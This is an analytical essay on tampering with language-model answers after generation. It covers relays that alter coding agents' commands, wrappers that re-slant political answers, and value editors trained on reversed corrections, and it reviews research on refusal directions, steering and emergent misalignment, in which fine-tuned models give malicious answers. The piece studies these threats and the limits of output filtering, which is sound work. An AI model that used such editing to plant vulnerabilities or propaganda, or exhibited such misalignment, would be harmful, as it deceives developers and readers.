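# Changing a language model's answer after it is generated, and the limits of output filtering

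## How does an answer travel from the model to the reader, and where can it be changed?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates replies to text. Chatbots run on such models, and so do coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer as a model directs. Most people use a model over the internet. The company that runs the model, called the provider, generates the answer on its own servers and sends it back. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM system as the model plus the parts around it, such as the user interface, the databases and the modules that process inputs and outputs. Several of those parts handle the finished answer before a person reads it or a program acts on it, and whoever controls one of them can rewrite the answer. Some of them belong to companies other than the provider.

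Developers train a model to follow certain values and rules, for instance to refuse help with a crime or to describe a war without taking a side. Researchers call this work alignment. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) use Wikipedia's definition, which is roughly the attempt to steer AI systems toward the goals, preferences and ethical principles that a person or group intends. They argue that better alignment may make a model easier to turn against its developer's values. One method they describe is to edit the model's answers without changing the model itself.

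An aligned answer fits the values and rules the developer trained the model to follow. A misaligned answer is the same answer changed to serve values opposed to the developer's. Calling an answer misaligned does not imply that either side's values are right, as West and Aydin note in a footnote. A dissident who removes official propaganda from a state chatbot's answers produces misaligned answers in this sense.

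Alignment shapes only the text the model generates. Luo, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) that a coding agent executes the text it receives, and nothing in the usual set-up ensures that this is the text the model generated.

### From the device to the provider

When a user types a question into an app on a laptop, the text is initially unencrypted, and the app, the browser and any browser extension with the right permissions can read or alter it. The app then encrypts the question and sends it.

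The encryption comes from TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also protects ordinary web pages. According to Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the specification of the current version, only the two endpoints of a connection should be able to see the data, and nobody should be able to modify it on the way without detection, even an attacker who controls the entire network. If the laptop connects straight to the provider, they are the two endpoints, and the question arrives as the user wrote it.

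Many requests pass through a relay, also called a router or gateway, which is a service between user and provider that forwards requests and answers and can read both. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions lower prices, convenient payment and access to models that a provider does not offer in the user's region as reasons for using one. Companies also use relays to manage keys and budgets in one place. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. It also reports that users have downloaded LiteLLM, a free program for running one's own relay, more than 240 million times from a single software library.

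Luo and colleagues examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and judged that a custom connection made sense for 25 of them, of which 23 accept one. In their abstract, they describe a configuration "used by" roughly 88% of mainstream agents. This slightly overstates the finding, because they counted programs that allow a relay, not people who use one.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each step at the relay. The laptop's TLS connection ends there, so the relay decrypts the request. It checks that the user has an account, picks one of its own accounts with the provider, attaches the provider's credential to the request, opens a second TLS connection and sends the request on. When the answer comes back, the relay decrypts that too, passes it along and records the usage for billing. Between the two connections, the relay holds all the traffic as plain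 text, including the question, the answer, any passwords or keys, and any commands the model has issued to an agent.

TLS protects each connection separately, so even when both are sound, it doesn't protect messages at the relay where they meet. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), an internet standard for signing web messages, starts from this limit, noting that TLS cannot guarantee a message arrives intact when its path consists of several TLS connections. Backman and colleagues had gateways and corporate inspection appliances in mind, but a relay for language models has the same structure. Luo and colleagues contrast it with the classic man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder must break the encryption, forge a certificate or hijack a network route. A relay operator needs to do none of this, because the user has asked the relay to decrypt the traffic. Luo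 and colleagues argue that users agree to let the relay read their messages in order to route them, but never to let it alter what their agents execute, yet no technical barrier prevents a relay that can read the messages from altering them.

A wrapper is a website or app that presents another company's model as its own service. Like a relay, it sits between the user and the provider. The user's connection ends at the wrapper's server, which then contacts the provider as an ordinary customer. Unlike someone who sets up a relay, who has to type in its address, a visitor to a wrapper may not know that a second company is involved.

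According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, a request may pass through several relays before it reaches a provider, each reading the plain text, while the user typically configures only the nearest one and cannot see the rest. Wu and colleagues conclude that a user may be able to tell that something is wrong with an answer but have no way to tell which relay caused it.

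### At the provider, and back again

The last TLS connection ends on the provider's servers, where the provider has the question in readable form. The provider may screen the question before the model generates an answer. In many services, an output filter then checks the answer.

An output filter checks generated text and passes, blocks or replaces it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes it as a layer between the model and the user that blocks or modifies whatever breaks a documented policy. The filter may be a fixed set of rules, a separate classifier, or the model itself in a second role. Often it is a guard model, which is a language model trained to filter inputs or outputs. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares several well-known guard models, including Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma.

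Output filters usually run at the end of the provider's or the application's own processing. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting agents, calls its output check the final enforcement point before the response reaches the user. That is true within the system its designers control, but if there is a relay beyond that system, the answer must still pass through it after the check.

Filters can also run at other points on the path. *Beyond Training* notes that OpenAI offers its moderation service as a separate endpoint, which an application's developer can call before or after generating an answer, while Amazon sells a configurable layer as part of its Bedrock cloud service. With OpenAI's endpoint, the developer decides whether any check happens. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) studies systems that, instead of only blocking a doubtful answer, rewrite it and screen the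 new version. Seen from outside, a provider that softens an answer and a relay that slants one make the same kind of change to the text. They differ in who makes the change, under what authority, and at which point on the path.

After the filter, the provider encrypts the answer and sends it back through the relay. The relay decrypts it, and may change it, before encrypting it again for the laptop. The laptop then verifies that the text has not changed since the relay sent it, but this check cannot detect changes the relay made. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the user's software and the model. Such a check would establish response integrity, which means that the answer received is the answer the model produced.

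Intermediaries routinely change messages for good reasons. Wu and colleagues count it as normal service when a relay converts an answer from one company's format to another's, returns a stored copy, or switches to a fallback model that the user has accepted. Backman and colleagues add that web protocols permit and sometimes require intermediaries to transform messages, and that nobody can draw a strict general line between safe and unsafe changes. A change to the text in transit therefore does not by itself establish tampering. The line is somewhat easier to draw for an agent, because a change to the command it will run matters more than a change to the spacing.

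### What the filter receives

Let *x* be the prompt, meaning the user's question with any instructions attached, and *y* the answer the model generates from it. Let *f* be the provider's output filter and *e* the edit that someone makes later. The edited answer is *y*+ = *e*(*y*).

With a direct connection, the reader receives *f*(*y*), the filter's output for the model's answer *y*. If the filter finds nothing wrong, *f*(*y*) is *y*. With an editor on the return path, the reader receives *e*(*f*(*y*)). When the filter has passed the answer, this equals *e*(*y*), which is *y*+. The filter runs before the editor creates *y*+, so it checks only *y*.

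**A filter that runs before the edit checks the original answer *y*, but not the edited answer *y*+.** Making the filter more accurate does not change this, because even a perfect filter would correctly pass an aligned answer before it was edited.

Blocking the answer does not reliably help either, because the editor can replace a refusal as easily as any other answer. In the crudest edit that Fu and colleagues study, the editor discards the provider's answer and delivers a substitute based on the request and the conversation so far. So *e* can depend on *x* and earlier turns as well as on *y*, and *e*(*y*) is shorthand.

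To judge *y*+, a filter has to run after the edit, giving *f*(*e*(*y*)). In practice, it has to sit on the user's side of the relay, in the agent's own software or on the reader's device. There it receives the edited text but has no copy of *y* to compare it with, so it can flag *y*+ only if *y*+ looks bad on its own. Fu and colleagues observe that existing checks on that side, such as lists of permitted commands or a second model reviewing the response, rest on the assumption that the response is the one the provider produced.

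Editing the answer is one of three kinds of tampering that West and Aydin distinguish:

- Tampering with the model changes the network's internal workings, for example by shifting its internal state just before it answers, and requires access that providers of the leading commercial models do not usually give.
- Tampering with the prompt changes *x* so as to push the model itself into a misaligned answer, as in the attacks known as jailbreaks.
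- Tampering with the output leaves the model and the prompt as they were and changes *y* afterwards.

The distinction matters for filtering because a successful jailbreak makes the model itself produce the bad text, which then has to get past the provider's filter. The same goes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. An edit made at a relay skips that hurdle. (A relay can tamper with prompts too, since it forwards them, but it then faces the filter like anybody else.)

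### Three cases

How useful a defence is depends on who edits the answer and who would want to know about the edit. Most situations fall into one of three cases.

**Case A: a relay changes a command sent to a coding agent.** Fu and colleagues divide an agent's answer into an explanation in ordinary language, which the developer reads, and a structured instruction to run a command or edit a file, which the software carries out. The relay can alter the instruction and leave the explanation unchanged. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to repair a known security flaw. The model returns a correct repair, but the relay changes one of the edits so that the code contains a weakness. The project's tests still pass, because they check whether the program works and not whether it is secure, and the agent reports a verified fix. According to Fu and colleagues, most users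 let their agents act without confirming each step, so a person may never look at the altered command. The relay's operator deceives the developer, and the provider is also unaware of the change, because it sent a harmless answer and cannot see what arrived.

**Case B: a wrapper re-slants political answers for its readers.** West and Aydin imagine an autocratic state that lacks the resources to train its own chatbot. It blocks a foreign chatbot and sets up a website that forwards users' messages to that chatbot and edits the answers before returning them. A value editor, a separate model that rewrites an answer to reflect other values and leaves the rest unchanged, could do the editing. In their example, "Putin initiated a military operation in Ukraine" is changed to say that Putin "was provoked into" one. The wrapper deceives its readers, who take the slant for the model's own account of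 events. It probably also deceives the provider, because it looks like any other paying customer. A site that openly rewrites answers, for example for children, would deceive nobody, and Wu and colleagues allow that a disclosed wrapper may be part of what the customer is buying.

**Case C: a user edits answers for their own use.** The user receives *y* as the model wrote it and then changes it, by hand or with a second model running on their own laptop. By then, every TLS connection has ended and all the provider's filters have finished running. The edit deceives nobody, but it may still matter to others. The user may be turning an acceptable answer into something the provider would have refused to write. They could also later publish the result as the model's own words, which could deceive readers.

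Response integrity fails in cases A and B. It holds in case C, but misaligned text still results. A cryptographic signature, which fails to verify if the signed text changes, could warn the developer in case A that the command is not the model's. The user in case C already knows that the misaligned text is not the model's.

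## How would a value editor turn an aligned answer into a misaligned one?

A value editor is meant to let the wrapper in case B re-slant thousands of answers without a person reading each one. West and Aydin released the idea in a 2024 preprint and published it in March 2025 as a three-page opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The column reports no experiment, and they did not train an editor. Their only evidence for this part is a short exchange with ChatGPT about one pair of sentences. The case for the value editor therefore rests on their reasoning and any support from other people's experiments.

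### What changes and what stays

In full, the Ukraine example turns "Putin initiated a military operation in Ukraine" into "Putin was provoked into a special operation in Ukraine".

| Part of the sentence | Aligned answer | Misaligned answer | What the words carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Putin | Putin | Fact, unchanged |
| How it began | initiated | was provoked into | Stance: the blame moves to somebody else |
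| What happened | a military operation | a special operation | Mostly stance: the act sounds less like war |
| Where | in Ukraine | in Ukraine | Fact, unchanged |

Fact and stance are not completely separate. "Was provoked into" shifts the blame, but it also implies that somebody did the provoking, which the original sentence does not claim. The original also takes some stance, since many newspapers would write "invasion". Still, the edit keeps most of the content. A reader who checks the name and the place will find both correct, which makes the new slant easier to accept.

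An editor can fail by leaving the old values visible in the answer, or by expressing the new ones but distorting the facts.

### Reading a correction backwards

A language model can learn to edit from pairs of texts, one before the edit and one after. Training a value editor would require many pairs in which the second text is the slanted one. The aligned model is the obvious source of these pairs, but it may refuse to write the slanted text. ChatGPT declined when West and Aydin asked it to make the neutral sentence justify the attack, but it returned the neutral sentence when they asked it to remove the justification from the slanted one.

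Either request, if granted, produces the same two sentences. Nothing in a pair fixes which text comes first, so a correction read backwards is an example of corruption. West and Aydin conclude that a model's refusal to corrupt texts offers little protection if the model readily corrects them. They add in a footnote that the slanted texts also determine the editor's values. Someone who wants a particular government's line can supply texts that already take it, without having to describe it to the model. (They go on to claim that better alignment yields better pairs, which needs evidence of its own.)

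Machine translation has long used a similar method, called back-translation. Suppose a team wants to translate English into Icelandic but has few translated texts. It has a machine translate Icelandic writing into English, then trains its own system to turn the machine's English back into the original Icelandic. The machine's mistakes end up in the input, while the system learns to write by training on genuine Icelandic. A value editor would likewise learn to write by training on genuinely slanted prose.

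A correction discards some of a text's content, whereas a good translation preserves it in both directions. Once ChatGPT has removed "was provoked into", nobody can tell from the neutral sentence that the original claimed provocation. Many different slanted texts would yield the same neutral one. An editor trained on reversed pairs therefore has to learn to add things that its input lacks. This is easy for a stock political line, because the same few claims recur, but the editor would have to guess at specific facts.

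Research on detoxification, which means rewriting abusive text politely while keeping its meaning, tests the direction that West and Aydin expect to be easy. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models rewrite toxic sentences in German, French, Spanish and Russian. They discarded refusals and near-copies and kept 16,000 pairs. Models trained on these pairs outperformed models trained on human-written ones, even when the two training sets were the same small size. So language models can write corrections good enough to train other models on, even if they aren't the leading commercial ones.

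In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to remove the hatred from 11,905 hateful social media posts. The model initially refused 4,103 of them, about a third, even though the task was to improve the text. Rewording the request got it to edit only 474 of those. West and Aydin's claim that an adversary could obtain "arbitrarily many" good pairs is therefore too strong for the worst material, where the text itself can trigger a refusal whatever the request. Political slant is usually milder than hate speech, so a model would probably refuse less often to correct it.

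Yuan and colleagues also measured how well detoxifiers preserve meaning. Using ordinary toxic text, they trained one detoxifier on corrections by a language model and another on corrections by people. The one trained on the model's corrections scored slightly higher for removing toxicity (0.98 against 0.96) and wrote more fluently, but it scored only 0.70 for preserving content, against 0.85 for the other. If the model's corrections lose content, an editor trained on them in reverse would learn to add content of its own.

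An aligned chatbot is a convenient source of corrections, but people have also written them without any language model. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) introduced a collection of 180,000 pairs of biased and neutral sentences, taken from edits that Wikipedia's volunteers made to keep articles impartial. This work is closer to the Ukraine example than work on insults is.

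### Correctors that already work

A value editor would be a corrector working toward different values, and researchers have built several correctors. The best documented comes from Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*. It is a small model that receives a question and a finished answer and writes a more helpful and less harmful version. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the large model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and let μ(*y*′ | *y*, *x*) be the probability that the corrector turns *y* into *y*′. The user then receives *y*′ with probability

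π′(*y*′ | *x*) = Σ μ(*y*′ | *y*, *x*) π(*y* | *x*),

where the sum runs over all the answers *y* that the large model might have given. The large model enters the formula only through its answers, so whoever runs the corrector needs no access to its internal workings. The formula holds whatever values μ serves, and it describes a value editor equally well.

Ji and colleagues trained the corrector once and attached it to 11 different models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which they could access only through the companies that provide them. The version with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) improved harmlessness by 23.8% on average across two sets of safety questions, and GPT-4's harmlessness improved by 26.9%. A version with two billion parameters did nearly as well on average. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that someone could in theory use their training data to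 build assistants for malicious purposes.

Later correctors are more selective. *Stream Aligner* (2025) works sentence by sentence and rewrites only the sentences that need correcting. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use six small add-ons to the answering model, each trained on one kind of harm, such as profanity, violence or social bias. Another add-on decides which of the six should handle an answer. Campbell and colleagues note that what counts as a harm depends on culture, regulation and politics, and they present users' ability to choose the correctors that suit them as an advantage.

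These systems show that a small second model can usefully rewrite a larger model's finished answers, but they are weaker evidence that it can change the values in an answer and leave everything else alone. Campbell and colleagues trained their correctors on pairs of separate answers to the same question, one unsafe and one safe. A corrector can learn from such pairs to write a different answer, which is easier than changing four words in a sentence and keeping the rest.

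Rewriting afterwards also seems less effective than intervening while the model writes. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) compared the two for questions about images. Having GPT-4o rewrite finished answers made them safer, but a method that acted during generation did better. A relay or wrapper can't intervene during generation, because it receives only the finished text.

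### The nearest tests of a value editor

Nobody appears to have published a test of the editor West and Aydin describe, which is built from an aligned model's corrections in reverse. The closest later work is *VISA* (2026), which aims to fit answers to a user's personal values. *VISA* trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to rewrite a text to express a chosen set of values while keeping its meaning. It compares this model with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Pro, which were given simple or elaborate instructions but no training for the task.

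Gemini-3-Pro came slightly closer to the target values in some settings but badly distorted the meaning. The small trained model matched GPT-4o on values and preserved the meaning better. Human judges preferred its rewrites and gave it the highest average score, 7.60 out of 10, for expressing the intended values. These results support the feasibility of West and Aydin's proposal by showing that a small specialised editor can shift values with less damage to the meaning than a much larger general model. They don't show whether the same would work for values opposed to the developer's, with the training pairs West and Aydin have in mind.

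A subtle slant may be harder to produce than a blatant one. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave a model one of 112 debate propositions and a stance on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument for that stance, and a second copy of the model judged which stance the argument took. Across nine models, the judged stance matched the intended one at most 69% of the time with the standard instructions. GPT-5.4's match rate was 99.6% for "agree strongly" but only 14.7% for "agree", usually because its arguments for the mild stance were judged to be extreme. Extra reasoning and an instruction to check its work raised its overall match rate from 59% to 77.5%.

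Some of that error may come from the model that reads the argument. Liu and colleagues ran a small comparison with human readers, on a single proposition, and it suggested that both stages contribute. Their models also wrote from scratch, and an editor that starts from an existing text may hold a middle position more steadily. Even so, the Ukraine sentence needs the kind of mild shift that these models handled worst. A clumsy editor would turn a neutral answer into a rant, which readers could spot more easily.

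### "Lazy evil"

West and Aydin call the strategy behind the wrapper "lazy evil". A rogue actor lets a powerful commercial model do the expensive work and then adjusts the result cheaply. The state in case B would get a chatbot that can explain a tax form, correct homework and discuss a novel. Most of its answers would contain nothing the state objects to, so the editor would only need to change the politically sensitive ones. The useful answers would also give people a reason to visit the site and trust it.

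The idea of an intermediary that changes the slant of other people's text is older than ChatGPT. *Viable Threat on News Reading* (2020) considers a news aggregator that generates left-leaning or right-leaning versions from original articles. The researchers trained early language models to write these versions, which read almost as fluently as human journalism. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) also lists ideologically slanted summaries of existing articles among the possible uses of language models. West and Aydin extend the idea to a live chatbot, with the intermediary editing its answers as they arrive.

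If a state only wants propaganda, it would be simpler to ask a model to write it. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 the central claims of 1,000 articles and asked for persuasive pieces in the style of propaganda. All three models produced them, including Llama, which ran on the researchers' own computers. ChatGPT's refusal in the Ukraine exchange therefore doesn't show how models treat slanted writing in general. A value editor makes most sense for an actor that wants a complete, convincing chatbot but can't get a good enough model to run on its own computers. As freely available models improve, fewer actors will be in that position.

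West and Aydin also argue that alignment research cannot generally stop value editing, because the editor works outside the model. In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), they and their coauthors later proposed making alignment part of a model's development from the start, instead of adding it once the model's abilities are in place. This might make the model harder to corrupt, but it would not stop an editor from changing an answer after the model has produced it.

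### What an editor cannot add

If the model refuses, the editor has no answer to re-slant and must supply the content of any substitute itself. It must also supply any fact it needs that *y* lacks.

Information theory makes this precise. Let *S* be a fact that the reader doesn't know, treated as a quantity with several possible values. The mutual information *I*(*S*; *Y*) measures how much, on average, seeing the answer *Y* reduces uncertainty about *S*. It is zero if the answer reveals nothing about *S*. The data-processing inequality states that if an editor makes *Y*+ from *Y* alone, then

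*I*(*S*; *Y*+) ≤ *I*(*S*; *Y*).

Rewriting cannot make the text more informative about *S* than it was, provided that *Y*+ has no further connection to *S* once *Y* is fixed. The editor may make random choices, as long as they are unrelated to *S*. If the model would give the same refusal whatever the value of *S*, the right-hand side is zero, so the edited text contains no information about *S* either.

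A real editor breaks the condition, because it is a language model with knowledge of its own. It may also see the question. Write *K* for everything the editor knows or can look up, and *X* for the question. The bound becomes

*I*(*S*; *Y*+) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*, *K*) + *I*(*S*; *Y* | *X*, *K*).

The first term on the right is the information about *S* already available from the question and the editor's knowledge. The second is the information the aligned model's answer adds. A refusal that depends only on the question adds none, so the second term is zero and the editor can do no better than it could without the large model.

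In *Aligner*, for example, Ji and colleagues found that when GPT-4 had been too cautious, their corrector improved the answer by adding information. GPT-4's refusal had not contained that information, so it had to come from the question and from what the corrector, a much smaller model, had learned in training.

Advertising follows the same pattern, because whoever inserts an advert has to supply the product's name and the sales pitch. *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) describes blending adverts into chatbot answers as "straightforward", even with basic instructions. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues built a collection of answers with automatically inserted adverts to test whether software could find them (*Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, 2024).

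The inequality is about information, which is not the same as usefulness. A mathematical proof follows from its axioms, so in this strict sense it contains no new information for someone who holds the axioms, yet finding it may take years. Similarly, a strong model's answer can contain work that an editor could not have done in practice. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that harmless answers from a strong, safeguarded model can be useful to weaker models without safeguards. The limit is therefore firm when the original answer is a refusal, but looser when it is helpful.

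The limit hardly matters for propaganda. When a reader asks an innocent question, such as how the war began, the aligned model supplies the names, dates and places. The answer lacks only the official line, which the state already has because it wrote it. Even if the editor invents a detail, the text may still persuade readers.

Dangerous technical knowledge is harder for an editor to supply than propaganda, because the missing fact is the whole point of the question and the model is likely to refuse to give it. If the editor invented the missing detail, the procedure would probably fail. Reading corrections backwards doesn't solve this problem, because that method starts from a stock of misaligned texts. Such texts are easy to find for propaganda, but for dangerous knowledge they would have to contain the knowledge itself, and anyone who had them would not need the editor to supply it.

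A safety warning often has to name the hazard, so an acceptable answer *y* may already contain a dangerous fact, and an editor can drop the warning and keep the fact. The limit on the editor depends on what *y* contains, whatever its tone, so a provider that keeps a dangerous fact out of *y* restricts what the editor can deliver. Keeping political slant out of *y* gives no such protection, because the editor can add its own.

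## Does better alignment make the editing easier?

West and Aydin expect value editors to get better as alignment improves. They call the general problem the AI alignment paradox: the better developers align a model with their own values, the easier they may make it for someone else to realign it with opposing ones. The part of their argument that concerns editing has three premises.

1. Alignment teaches a model to separate good from bad, by its developer's standards.
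2. The more cleanly this distinction stands apart from everything else the model represents, the easier it is to invert.
3. A better-aligned model corrects bad text more readily and more precisely, so its corrections, read backwards, make better training pairs for a value editor.

Premises 1 and 2 together concern tampering with the model itself. West and Aydin describe a "sign-inversion" attack, in which someone reverses the model's behaviour along the good–bad distinction and leaves its other behaviour alone. A value editor, which inverts nothing inside the aligned model, depends on premise 3. Premise 1 matters to it only as a reason to believe premise 3. Most of the relevant experiments test premise 2.

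### Where a model learns good from bad

West and Aydin defend premise 1 by arguing that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad. They add that developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad. Anthropic, for instance, presented its "Constitutional AI" method as training for harmlessness.

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. In post-training, which includes most alignment work, it learns to act as an assistant and follow its developer's rules. If premise 1 holds, post-training should supply the distinction between good and bad, or at least sharpen it.

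Much of the distinction seems to exist earlier. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models that had become misaligned after training on harmful examples. They found that the harmful training had strengthened some features, meaning patterns of internal activity that go with a recognisable theme. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text linked to the features that drove the misbehaviour, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

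Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on a question before harmful training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. The prediction worked for the model with only pre-training as well as for the finished assistant.

So a model may learn to tell good from bad before anyone aligns it, and alignment may mainly change how it uses the distinction. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model had a small set of internal directions separating a reckless speaker from a careful one before any harmful training. But the model had already been through post-training, so the directions could have come from either pre-training or post-training. If they came from pre-training, it isn't obvious that better alignment sharpens them.

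### Whether a clean distinction is easier to invert

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and produces the next word from that. Such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a kind of behaviour. Let *v*(*x*) be the state just before the model gives a neutral answer to the question *x*. In West and Aydin's example, the state just before a pro-Putin answer is roughly

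*v*+(*x*) ≈ *v*(*x*) + *c*,

where the steering vector *c* is the same for every question. Adding *c* pushes the model toward pro-Putin answers, and subtracting it pushes the other way. West and Aydin draw the neutral and slanted states of a strongly aligned model as two separate clouds, and those of a weakly aligned model as overlapping clouds, where the same push often fails. The drawing is an illustration and contains no measurements.

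The drawing would be right if, along *c*, the neutral states followed a bell curve around one centre with standard deviation σ, and the slanted states had their centre at a distance *d* from it. A push of length *d* would then carry a neutral state past the midpoint with probability Φ(*d*/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 69% when *d* equals σ and 98% when *d* is four times σ, so cleaner separation would make the push more reliable, as premise 2 requires.

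However, if alignment separates the clouds by moving them apart rather than by tightening each one, the push also has to be longer, and long pushes damage the text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, steered GPT-4o in this way and had to limit the push's strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. A sign inversion that changes nothing else is therefore harder to achieve than the formula suggests.

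Refusal is a well-studied example of such a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made the model refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them had similar effects on how much the model refused. These findings show that a model can represent an important behaviour compactly, but not that better alignment makes the representation easier to exploit.

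#### The flipped reward

The most literal sign inversion was an accident. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on people's judgements of its output. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the model's size as 774 million parameters. Training of this kind tries to maximise

*r* − β·KL,

where *r* is a reward for text that people would prefer, KL measures how far the model has drifted from the one it started as, and β sets the weight of that penalty. The penalty keeps the model writing natural language while it chases the reward.

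*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore maximised −*r* − β·KL, and the model learned to write natural language with negative sentiment, which the paper calls "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

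The accident shows that a measure of good text can also serve as a measure of bad text. A more accurate measure would presumably give a more accurate inversion, which is close to West and Aydin's argument. But the people running this training had access to the reward function and the model's parameters, while a wrapper that only receives a chatbot's answers has access to neither.

#### Emergent misalignment

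In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf reports that the model did this in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

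A lesson about code spread to advice about crime and praise for dictators, which suggests that the training shifted a general distinction between good and bad. Several experiments support this reading. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models they had spoiled. Nadaf prevented the effect by blocking the directions for the reckless speaker throughout the harmful training. This cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model without any harmful training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. (Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the separation was not perfectly clean.)

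Steering can also correct a misaligned model, at least partly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. Steering it with an honesty vector taken from the aligned model lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

It is unclear whether all this amounts to a single good–bad axis. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar directions in separately trained models. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice recommend harmful things directly. It adds that researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread.

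The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, where 7.5% of answers to the original eight questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after secure code. They then tried 12 open models. Only two showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice, which is closer in subject to the test questions, made all 12 misaligned.

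#### Do better-aligned models fall further?

If better alignment makes a model easier to invert, the same harmful training should change a well-aligned model more than a poorly aligned one. Schreiber and Goldstein's results don't clearly support this prediction. Models that started out better aligned did lose more when they learned from insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 that remained after allowing for model size, but a model with a higher starting score also has more to lose. When Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the change that came from training on secure code, the correlation shrank to −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to any further training.

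Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison, between GPT-4o and a version of it without safety training. Training on examples of bad advice made the two about equally misaligned. In a second experiment, they used OpenAI's o3-mini and rewarded it for bad answers instead of showing it examples. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, which is the opposite of what the paradox implies.

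Another possibility is that harmful training erases alignment without inverting it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the pre-trained base, the aligned assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code. The aligned version gave a low probability to a sentence about wanting to kill people. The other two gave it similarly high probabilities, as though the harmful training had returned the model to its earlier state. On this account, a better-aligned model can lose more alignment, but it ends up no worse than it was before it was aligned.

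Nadaf's strongest steering went beyond what harmful training had produced, and the GPT-2 accident effectively optimized a model for bad output, so inversion is possible. But the evidence that better alignment makes inversion easier is weak, and the cleanest comparisons don't support that claim.

### From internal states to written corrections

All these experiments involve people who can retrain a model or alter its internal state, but the wrapper in case B has only the text of the answers. We can conclude that a clean internal distinction would produce a better value editor only if we assume that the distinction helps the model recognise bad text, that better recognition leads to more precise corrections, and that more precise corrections, used in reverse, train a better editor. Evidence about a model's internals is relevant to at most the first assumption.

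Emergent misalignment might even hinder the adversary. A value editor trained on slanted text has learned from a narrow set of bad examples. If it generalized too broadly from them, it might start to distort answers unrelated to the war in Ukraine, and readers would be more likely to notice.

West and Aydin argue for premise 3 by saying that turning bad text into good is "precisely the kind of thing the aligned model was trained to do". Experiments on correction give this mixed support. GPT-4o-mini initially refused to clean up about a third of the hateful posts that Yuan and colleagues gave it, so stronger training against hateful text can make a model less willing to correct it. A well-aligned model may also rewrite more than necessary, for example by adding context or a caveat, and the reversed pair would then contain changes unrelated to the slant. A newer chatbot may write more precise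 corrections than an older one because it is better at editing, whatever its values.

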